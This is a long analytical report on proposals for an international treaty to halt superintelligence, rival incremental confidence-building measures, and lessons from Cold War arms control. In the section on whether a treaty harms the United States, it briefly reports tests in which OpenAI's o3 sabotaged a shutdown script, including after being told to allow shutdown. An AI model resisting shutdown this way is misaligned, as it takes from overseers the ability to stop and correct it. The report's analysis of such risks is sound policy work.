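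The draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort. A member with credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, and would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack only afterwards, and again either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

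Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat in the treaty makes it a better deterrent. Between nuclear powers, however, such a clause could turn a mistaken suspicion into the accidental war that confidence-building measures are meant to prevent. It would also make hotlines more necessary, and Scher and colleagues include AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing among the steps governments could take today.

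### Why the parts depend on one another

Developers improve AI by using more computing power and by finding better algorithms. If a treaty limited only one of these, developers could keep improving AI through the other. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that a ceiling on computing power would not stop progress by itself, because developers would continue to improve their data and algorithms.

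Each rule about chips needs another rule to support it. Inspectors cannot check a training limit without a register of existing chips, and the register would soon be out of date if factories could ship new chips unrecorded. Members would also need export controls and some means of enforcement, or a country outside the agreement could build what members had given up. Treaty advocates therefore worry about a compromise that keeps only the easier provisions. They do not insist on a single document, and Scher and colleagues expect that several agreements would cover different parts of the plan.

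The draft also responds to R Street's complaint that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. It counts the operations used to train a model, and Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits that forced countries to scrap ships they already had. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The count stays meaningful only if research slows too, so the rest of the treaty depends on its restrictions on research, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

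Governments would also want to know when the restrictions might end. The draft has no expiry date. The proposal suggests lifting the limits after alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work. Finke surveyed agreements on arms and the environment, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified when success would make the whole treaty unnecessary. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which an organisation created for the purpose would set the conditions for resuming development.

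MIRI's draft treaty would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to surrender or disable its large clusters during that time. Even then, other members could attack it if it started building superintelligence. Finke suggests four months' notice, because a signatory may need to respond quickly if an outsider starts to catch up. Finke also argues that states are more willing to join an agreement they can leave. A shorter notice period might therefore bring in more members, but it would give the others less time to react when one left.

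### Can anyone say what the treaty would contain?

MIRI's draft AI treaty has 15 articles, which answer the simplest version of the objection that such a treaty is too vague to negotiate. But Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and leave the exact definition of an AI chip, among other things, to later annexes. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, which is one reason the draft counts computing operations instead.

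Treaty advocates also reply that governments rarely know the details of an agreement before they start negotiating. Countries open trade talks because they want more trade, then discover during the bargaining which industries each insists on protecting. They do need a shared goal at the start. The members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021 that they needed a pandemic treaty but disagreed about its purpose, and the resulting text contains few firm commitments.

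The reply is a persuasive reason to begin talks without a finished text. It also implies that the main obstacle is agreeing on the goal. Washington and Beijing would both have to want nobody, including themselves, to build superintelligence, and better drafting cannot make them want that.

### Would a treaty harm the United States?

Other critics think AI arms control would be worse for the United States than no agreement. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China would sign a treaty in order to cheat. American law would hold American companies to the treaty's terms, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies ignored them. They add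 that China is behind in leading models and chips, so secretly ignoring an agreed slowdown would help it catch up. As precedents, they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

MIRI's draft treaty is designed for parties that do not trust each other, and it would place American inspectors in Chinese data centres. The Treaty of Versailles is an awkward precedent for Dodge and Hochberg's case because, as they acknowledge, other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. The draft's clause on protective actions is meant to prevent a repeat, but it would still depend on governments being willing to use it.

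Their objection has more force against the research ban. Interviews and whistleblowers are less reliable in a country where scientists risk severe punishment for telling foreigners about state projects. An offer of asylum helps only those who can get out. The United States could have good evidence about large Chinese data centres but much weaker evidence about what Chinese researchers were working on.

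Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors cannot verify limits on AI. The same model might write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, they say, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. According to their footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument. It is a good argument against rules on how people use a finished model, but MIRI's central limit applies to training, which leaves more evidence. Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas running a finished model needs far less communication between chips. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips to make large training runs impractical. Scher admits that research on such methods is at an early stage and that better ways to train across scattered chips might defeat them.

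Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access while developing AI as fast as possible. They think the West could keep control of these inputs for up to ten years. But their policy, like the treaty, requires knowing where the chips go, and they describe current enforcement as leaky. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

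Smuggling is a problem for both plans. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100 chips have probably reached China illegally. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16. A treaty would at least oblige the Chinese government to help find these chips, whereas export controls give it a strong incentive not to help.

The deeper disagreement is about what would happen if the United States won the race. Dodge and Hochberg take seriously the evidence that AI systems can resist control. They describe tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Yet keeping the technology from China would not help if an American system escaped. Scher and colleagues concede that if the winner could control superintelligence,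 a treaty would make the United States give up a valuable lead. But the lead would be worthless if nobody could control it. The choice between the two policies therefore depends more on how hard alignment is than on whether China keeps its promises.

### Public support without political will

MIRI says the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist. In mid-2025, it writes, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. MIRI believes leaders would act if they understood the danger. It wants a text ready for that moment and, in the meantime, a staged route towards the agreement.

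Two public appeals in 2025 tried to create some of this will. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, among the statement's supporters. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, including five Nobel laureates. The statement does not mention a treaty or explain how anyone would enforce the ban, which probably made it easier for people with such different politics to sign.

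A month earlier, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, had launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

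The organisers deliberately endorse no particular red line. Their examples include bans on AI control of nuclear launches, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot switch off. Many incrementalists would support the first ban, and a government could accept all three while still allowing superintelligence that people can switch off. A signature therefore shows support for binding rules, but not necessarily for the halt that MIRI proposes.

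By September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States were calling for a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support one, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). These proposals were for national laws, which could set an example but, by the treaty advocates' reasoning, would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

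The same month, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls for stronger controls but wanted every country to act at once, with licensing, legal liability and a halt to AI that improves itself. At the same UN meeting, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His position matters more to MIRI's plan than the 22 signatures do, because the executive council cannot exist without the United States.

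## Proposals that combine small steps with a treaty

Neither the US nor China is ready to negotiate a halt to AI development, so treaty advocates have to decide what to ask for in the meantime. Incrementalists ask for much of the same. Several proposals combine these small steps with a later agreement, and they differ mainly over what would lead governments to take up that agreement. Political will might grow over time, a sudden scare might prompt governments to act, or AI companies might accept restraint before any government requires it.

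### MIRI's staged scenario

Scher and colleagues attach to their draft treaty a description of how the United States and China might reach it. They call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They say it resembles the way earlier arms control agreements came about, and that it would let governments act before they have the political will for a full treaty. The scenario has six stages:

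1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Their governments begin to track chips, share information about AI and fund research on verification.
2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials set up secure lines to one another. Each year the two governments confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems and the size and location of their data centres, but keep the models themselves secret. They also give notice of training runs and deployments above an agreed size, and other countries start making voluntary disclosures.
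3. The two governments negotiate limits on training, chips and research. At the same time they test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

Most of the first two stages would suit an incrementalist. The promise about cyberattacks is closer to arms control, but a rival could not verify it in advance, just as it could not verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. The annual disclosures go further than most of the practitioners' proposals. Treaty inspectors could not start work without a list of the other side's data centres, though a hotline does not need one.

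Diplomacy, chip tracking and verification research would run in parallel from the start, long before there were any limits to verify. But the scenario has no dates and includes no event that would move the governments from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues say only that larger steps would follow as political will increases.

The gap matters most after stage two. Each country gives up little until then, but the two must next negotiate nearly every contentious issue at once. They could easily stop there for years, still exchanging annual reports on schedule and calling the arrangement a success.

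Governments might instead agree to move on to the next step once AI looked dangerous enough. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the MIRI draft, warns that they may get no clear signal, because nobody can say what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how many untracked chips would be too many. If they found out late, a dangerous model would be hard to contain. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful, the files of the best openly released models come to about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

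Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and judges how easily each could be reversed. Three of the five political developments are reversible, including states' refusal to accept verification. Only one of the ten technical developments is reversible, and five are almost impossible to undo. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a government waiting for better politics may get them only after it has lost the technical means to restrain AI.

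### Measures that governments could begin today

MIRI's draft also lists steps to take now. A few need Chinese cooperation: setting up AI hotlines between key officials, exchanging the locations of large data centres, and agreeing on common standards for testing whether openly released models could help someone make a biological weapon. The United States could take most of the others alone. It could map where AI chips are and how smugglers move them, run verification trials using satellite images, arrange for AI companies to brief officials privately on new capabilities, and rehearse its response to an AI incident. It could also fund research on "trigger points", the findings that should prompt safety measures, because the staged scenario lacks them.

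Barnett would add chips that work only if they report their location. Small buyers would rent computing power over the internet instead of owning chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large sites. AI companies might have government inspectors permanently on their premises, as American nuclear plants do. Barnett thinks these measures would cost relatively little today. They might still be expensive for a chipmaker that lost its smaller customers.

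These measures can be taken in any order, so a delay in one need not hold up the rest. The bigger problem is that they can also serve a very different policy. Both lists include keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries, much as Dodge and Hochberg would do to hold China back. Such preparation could make it harder to reach agreement on a treaty, even if it made the treaty easier to verify.

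### Agreements prepared for a crisis

*The Scramble*, a 2026 forum post, argues that there won't be time to proceed in stages. It predicts that a president will eventually become convinced that AI is about to slip out of human control, and will want a deal within weeks. Its model is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy handled in 13 days with about 15 advisers, rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took years of work.

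During the scramble, which would last two to four weeks, the American government would strike a first bargain with its own AI companies and with China. This interim deal would give negotiators about three months to reach a durable agreement that included other countries and perhaps involved Congress. Superintelligence might come later, if people wanted it and knew how to build it safely.

The interim deal would let AI development continue but require developers to stop before recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Officials would closely watch the few data centres large enough for such work. American companies would sign a "Pacing Charter" that set out what they would not do and how they would check on one another. Signing would be voluntary, although the government could put pressure on companies.

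Diplomacy, safety research and work on better verification tools would all proceed during those three months. *The Scramble* estimates that fewer than 100 full-time staff are now thinking seriously about how to verify limits on frontier AI, and suggests that this number could grow at least a hundredfold once a president took charge.

Because the money and staff would arrive only after the decision, the post recommends preparing now for the first few weeks. Someone should already have written a memo for the president estimating America's lead and the danger of continuing. Officials would need a plan for using the tools they trust, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. They would also need terms for the companies' charter, an idea of what China would do without a deal, and rules for ending the pause. More elaborate technology, such as cryptographic proof of how a model was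 trained, could wait until the interim deal was in place.

That last piece of advice is questionable. Scher and colleagues recommend starting research today on chips that can report on their own use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible methods, says some of them would take one to two years. A three-month interim deal would expire long before then. Huge spending and help from AI systems might shorten the work, but a government that relied on this would be betting that the deal would be extended.

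The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* spreads a similar idea over a decade. In this scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post that supports the plan, describes a crude, rushed stopgap deal that develops into a mature system under which each country can see all the other's AI research. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

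A pause of that length may be hard to keep up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. With more chips, a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival would have less time to notice and respond. Deterring a breakout would therefore take more and more monitoring, until one of the countries lost more from the monitoring than it gained from the agreement.

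In Gan's main example, the trailing country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it could no longer learn from the leader's advances. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months. With these numbers, the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides would keep it worthwhile until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring would keep it worthwhile until month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would have no workable agreement.

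The exact months depend on assumed values, and Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project rather than measuring it, so the direction of the result is more useful. The three months in *The Scramble* are well within the model's limit. The pause in *AI 2040* would last five years, longer than either extension alone would allow. The model also gives a reason to work on cheap monitoring before a crisis, since spies and hurried inspections could be expensive. A badly frightened government would presumably pay more for monitoring, which supports the argument of *The Scramble*.

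A crisis plan depends on that fright, which may never come or may come only after somebody has trained a dangerous model. If it came in Washington but not in Beijing, the United States could slow down alone only while its lead lasted. *The Scramble* gives a rough estimate of 10 to 14 months for China to catch up.

An interim deal could also expire with nothing to replace it. Finke thinks a fixed expiry date suits a stopgap, but companies that expected no renewal would spend the pause preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. *The Scramble* leaves open what would end the pause and who would approve ending it.

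*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the longer plan, finds a related gap. The plan explains how each country could see the other's computing power and, as a last resort, destroy it, but contains almost nothing on how they would decide what to permit. The countries might agree to pause and then agree on nothing else, with no remedy for a dispute short of destroying each other's data centres.

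In a plan like this, hotlines and regular talks would exist so that officials who had to make a deal in three weeks already knew whom to call. Barnett notes that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, and that rebuilding the channels afterwards would be extremely hard even if both governments had come to fear AI. A treaty advocate who expects a crisis therefore has good reason to want the channels that incrementalists propose in place beforehand, whether or not they build any trust.

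### A larger part for AI laboratories

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), scholars at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, look for restraint outside the usual diplomatic forums in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. Anticipatory arms control means seeking restraint before a technology becomes militarised or difficult to restrict. AI companies decide whether and how to release a new model, often before regulators understand it. Shaw and colleagues want companies to decide this with governments and weapons experts, at least where nuclear or biological weapons are concerned.

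The Martin Center began the process in April 2026 with a conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. More than 100 people from government, universities, think tanks and the AI industry attended. The organisers later published seven principles, but no state has agreed to a limit. One principle requires meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and another requires AI developers to help anticipate risks.

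The process would run alongside the existing treaties, which Shaw and colleagues want to strengthen but consider too slow for AI. Negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from their draft. AI could also help with older kinds of verification, for example by spotting changes at a sensitive site in satellite images or giving inspectors a digital copy of a facility to study before they visit.

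A second conference is due in April 2027, with UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners, but the process has no deadline or triggering event for turning the principles into rules. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that several problems could stall it. Many companies and investors do not think nuclear and biological restraint is their responsibility. Few people have the right expertise, and the laboratories compete to hire them. If Western states and their richest companies dominated the meetings, other countries would have little reason to accept the results.

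Several leading AI companies have endorsed the process, but they give up little by doing so, and none of them can be sure from the principles that competitors would hold back too.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Members would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies that complied could charge governments more and keep access to valuable markets, while others would risk exclusion. This gives companies a better reason to take part than a conference does, though the states would still have to agree on whom to exclude.

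Neither proposal would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Shaw and colleagues deliberately focus on risks broader than a terrorist building a bomb with AI's help but short of human extinction. Treaty advocates could welcome a forum where laboratories and governments discuss thresholds, but its success would not bring the MIRI draft much closer to adoption.

### What hotlines and verification research leave unsettled

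Even if both camps accept hotlines and research on verification, they would still disagree about what officials should discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep to technical risks that both countries face, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and would leave out export controls and policy on openly released models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty from the September 2026 talks either, but it wanted the two governments to start discussing how to slow AI development at those talks. Barnett would have the governments tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased models can do.

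That is more information than two governments need to prevent a misunderstanding. Treaty advocates want it early, before chips spread further. An incrementalist could reply that asking for it now might end the talks, and that governments would gain more from a modest exchange that lasts.

The camps also differ on how good verification must be before the first limit takes effect. Lamberth and Scharre's doubts about inspecting software suggest solving the technical problems first. *The Scramble* would impose a limit using the capabilities intelligence agencies already have and improve verification afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* partly supports both sides, arguing that effective verification could help bring agreements about and that imperfect methods could work well in combination.

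AI companies can go on training larger models during most of this preparatory work. Scher and colleagues want the American government to identify milestones in AI development and decide how to respond to them before companies reach them. An incrementalist can support the research behind those milestones and still refuse to promise, years ahead, what a government will do when a company passes one.

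## Did small steps lead to the large nuclear treaties?

Incrementalists rely heavily on the fact that hotlines and notifications came before the treaties that cut nuclear arsenals. But that order doesn't show that the small steps caused the treaties. A frightening crisis or a new leader could have caused both, and some of the small steps came out of negotiations that were already under way over arms limits.

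### From the Baruch Plan to START I

The first proposal was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control uranium supplies and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan had stalled by the end of the year, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

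*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Others argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. If they are right, the plan's ambition was not its only problem, and an AI treaty could meet the same objection, because a freeze would favour whichever country was ahead when it began.

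Incrementalists can fairly cite the Baruch Plan as a warning against trying to settle everything at once, but small steps did no better at the time. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that the idea of a direct line between Washington and Moscow made no progress in 1958. A conference that year on preventing surprise attacks also failed.

Agreements came more often after 1962. These are the main ones up to the end of the Cold War:

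| Signed | Agreement | Main effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline memorandum | Linked Washington and Moscow by teletype | CBM |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests except underground | Limit |
| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Barred most members from acquiring nuclear weapons | Limit |
| September 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Required notice of nuclear accidents and some missile launches | CBM |
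| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Set rules for encounters between ships and aircraft | CBM |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Froze numbers of missile launchers and restricted missile defences | Limit |
| August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | Asked for notice of large military exercises in Europe | CBM |
| September 1986 | Stockholm Document | Tightened the rules on notice and added inspections | CBM |
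| September 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers agreement | Set up an office in each capital to exchange notifications | CBM |
| December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles | Limit |
| July 1991 | START I | Cut long-range nuclear forces | Limit |

Talks on a test ban began in 1958, well before the hotline agreement, although the treaty was signed after it. The talks stalled over how to inspect for underground explosions. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, so neither side had to admit inspectors, and they finished in less than two weeks.

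The two small steps of 1971 were by-products of negotiations about limits that were already under way. The SALT negotiators had been meeting since November 1969, and they set up two working groups to deal with the danger of accidental war. One produced the Accidents Measures Agreement and the other an agreement to upgrade the hotline. The governments signed both on the same day.

It is hard to see how the Incidents at Sea Agreement could have led to SALT I, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two only a day apart, at the same Moscow summit. Moss, a historian of the period writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the United States proposed the naval talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. The first round took place the same week the two governments announced the summit. The naval agreement was one of nearly a dozen they signed there.

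The Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, demilitarised the continent, banned nuclear explosions there and gave members the right to inspect one another's stations. It was an easy case, because neither superpower had forces in Antarctica and the main purpose was science. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in one place before they set up a hotline.

The 1980s are the best remaining case for starting with small steps. The measures agreed at Helsinki and Stockholm came before the INF Treaty and START I, and some of their procedures carried over into those treaties.

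### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The hotline was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. That July, the Soviet Union had proposed better communication between heads of government and advance notice of large military movements, but only as part of a treaty on general and complete disarmament, according to a history from the Federation of American Scientists. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, and at one point Kennedy's advisers had to choose how to answer two contradictory letters.

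On 12 December 1962 the United States circulated a list of measures against accidental war and suggested that governments could adopt them as a group or separately, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. To Washington's surprise, the Soviet Union accepted one of them, a hotline, in April 1963. The line opened on 30 August.

The history of the hotline supports the incrementalists on one point. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow's insistence on a much broader treaty had held up a small measure that both sides could use. It took the crisis to change that, and the crisis also made both governments more willing to finish the test ban. In a speech in June 1963, Kennedy praised the planned direct line and announced new test-ban talks in Moscow. The hotline agreement came about seven weeks before the test ban treaty, but that order is very little evidence that one led to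 the other.

The hotline's later record also doesn't suggest that it did much to help bring about arms limits. Leaders used it sparingly, mostly during other countries' wars. They exchanged 20 messages during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Johnson used some of them to reassure Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to warn of a clash that could end in catastrophe, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. During the India-Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". Miller concludes that a hotline's effect depends on what leaders choose to send.

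### Satellites, parity and Gorbachev

Reconnaissance satellites explain SALT I better than the hotline does. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons, but a few years later they accepted a fairly similar one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

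Their model makes the reasoning precise. One state can arm secretly, and its rival watches with spies and satellites. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the total the two sides save by not arming or fighting, which the rival can use to reward restraint. W is how well the cheater expects to do once armed, V is how well it would do if the deal collapsed, k is the cost of the programme, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better satellites raise τ, which increases the left side without changing the right. A hotline changes none of these terms directly.

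The missile balance also changed between 1964 and 1972. The United States had a large lead in 1964, which a freeze would have preserved. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up, and it had moved ahead in land-based missiles. Each side could now accept a freeze without accepting permanent inferiority. Since parity and satellites arrived at about the same time, it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

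Parity may also have helped with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to one work in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Incrementalists look for shared interests like this one, but it led directly to a treaty.

The treaty then had some of the effects people usually expect of a CBM. Nixon pushed for its ratification soon after taking office, only months after the Soviet army had crushed the Prague Spring. Moss thinks this showed Moscow that Nixon was serious about arms control. But according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, his administration sought disarmament, stability and military advantage at once in the ABM Treaty.

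By the 1980s the main obstacle was inspection. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and sat on mobile launchers, which could move at night to avoid detection by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators limited continuous monitoring to a single missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, American engineers would use a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

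Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. According to Coe and Vaynman, these leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to office in March 1985, and his predecessors seem unlikely to have reached that conclusion.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* offers a more general explanation. It catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval inside a country can make agreement with its enemies more likely. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign anything, but if a change of leadership makes it less sure, it may take the risk, provided the agreement includes strong monitoring. In 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether Gorbachev's government meant what it said, while Soviet advisers were studying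 the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. On this account, uncertainty helped bring about the INF Treaty, which fits poorly with the idea that rivals must build confidence first.

Countries have reached arms control agreements when relations were tense as well as when they were good. An article in War on the Rocks lists the INF Treaty as a product of tense relations and SALT I as a product of détente. The end of the Cold War was probably decisive for START I and the cuts that followed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* says agreements to cap and reduce strategic weapons became relatively easy once the ideological rivalry had ended.

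### What carried over from the small steps

Crises, satellites and leaders explain most of why governments signed when they did. The small steps had more influence on how the treaties worked.

The clearest link is inspection practice. The Helsinki Final Act called for 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, but did not provide for inspections. At Stockholm in 1986, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers inspect military activity on its territory, with no right to refuse. American officers carried out the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987, a little over three months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. By then the Soviet army had received American inspectors without serious trouble. But Gorbachev's government made both concessions, and it might well have accepted the INF inspections without the Stockholm ones.

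The system for sending notifications also carried over from the small steps to the large treaties. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988 and soon handled the messages that the INF Treaty required, and later those required by START I and New START. Without the centres, negotiators would have had to create something similar, which would have taken time but probably wouldn't have stopped them.

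A few people moved between the two kinds of work. John Warner led the American side in the Incidents at Sea talks and then, as a senator, campaigned with Sam Nunn for what became the risk reduction centres. Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American agency that carried out INF inspections, had earlier commanded the US military liaison mission in East Germany, which watched Soviet forces there under a 1947 agreement. Their experience supports the incrementalist claim about habits and vocabulary. It shows that small steps prepared people to carry out a treaty, but it doesn't show that those steps made anyone want one.

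For AI, this suggests that governments could develop notification formats and inspection methods before they agree on limits, much as MIRI's staged scenario proposes. But the Cold War gives little reason to expect that this work will lead to limits.

### Fewer incidents at sea

CBMs can be worth having even if they don't lead to treaties, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record of any CBM. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, while making close passes of an American aircraft carrier. It was one of many such encounters. Ships bumped each other on purpose, and each navy rehearsed attacks on the other.

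Under the 1972 agreement, ships had to keep clear of each other and could not simulate attacks on another ship, launch objects towards it or shine lights at its bridge. Pilots had to be careful near ships that were launching aircraft. The navies would normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activity, exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to go over what had happened.

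*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) gives the most specific figure, a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years, but takes it from an article by a retired American admiral. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) also describes a substantial fall over the first decade, without giving a count.

Incidents fell by 60%, but other things changed at the same time. In an earlier book, Winkler traced the incidents partly to American involvement in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Détente was also at its height. Encounters can also become rarer without any agreement. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) reports that air battles around the Soviet Union killed more than 100 Americans and Soviets between 1945 and 1960, and that such incidents fell sharply once satellites could do the work of spy planes.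 Satellites were already in service by 1972, so they can't easily explain the later fall at sea.

The responses to specific complaints are better evidence, and they did not depend on good relations. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when American officers raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, the harassment stopped. The Americans in turn changed the way their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Later that year, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the ships backed off.

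The agreement also survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which stopped the US Senate from ratifying SALT II, the successor to SALT I. The naval meetings continued, although the US Navy had complained of eight Soviet violations in April 1980 alone. Some officials wanted to postpone that year's review. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a legal adviser persuaded them that the review was the right place to raise the violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment.

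Part of the reason was that the Soviet navy liked the agreement, which gave it a direct relationship with the US Navy that the Soviet army didn't have. Both navies also wanted to sail freely around the world. Pedrozo thinks these conditions don't hold with China, which disputes American rights in waters near its coast and often uses fishing boats and law-enforcement vessels that a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't cover. An AI agreement between governments could have a similar gap if private companies ran the systems that caused the trouble.

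Rules like those in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement work best against accidents and bravado. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about where the Americans could sail. Russian attack aircraft made low passes over American destroyers in 2016 and 2017, while the agreement was still in force.

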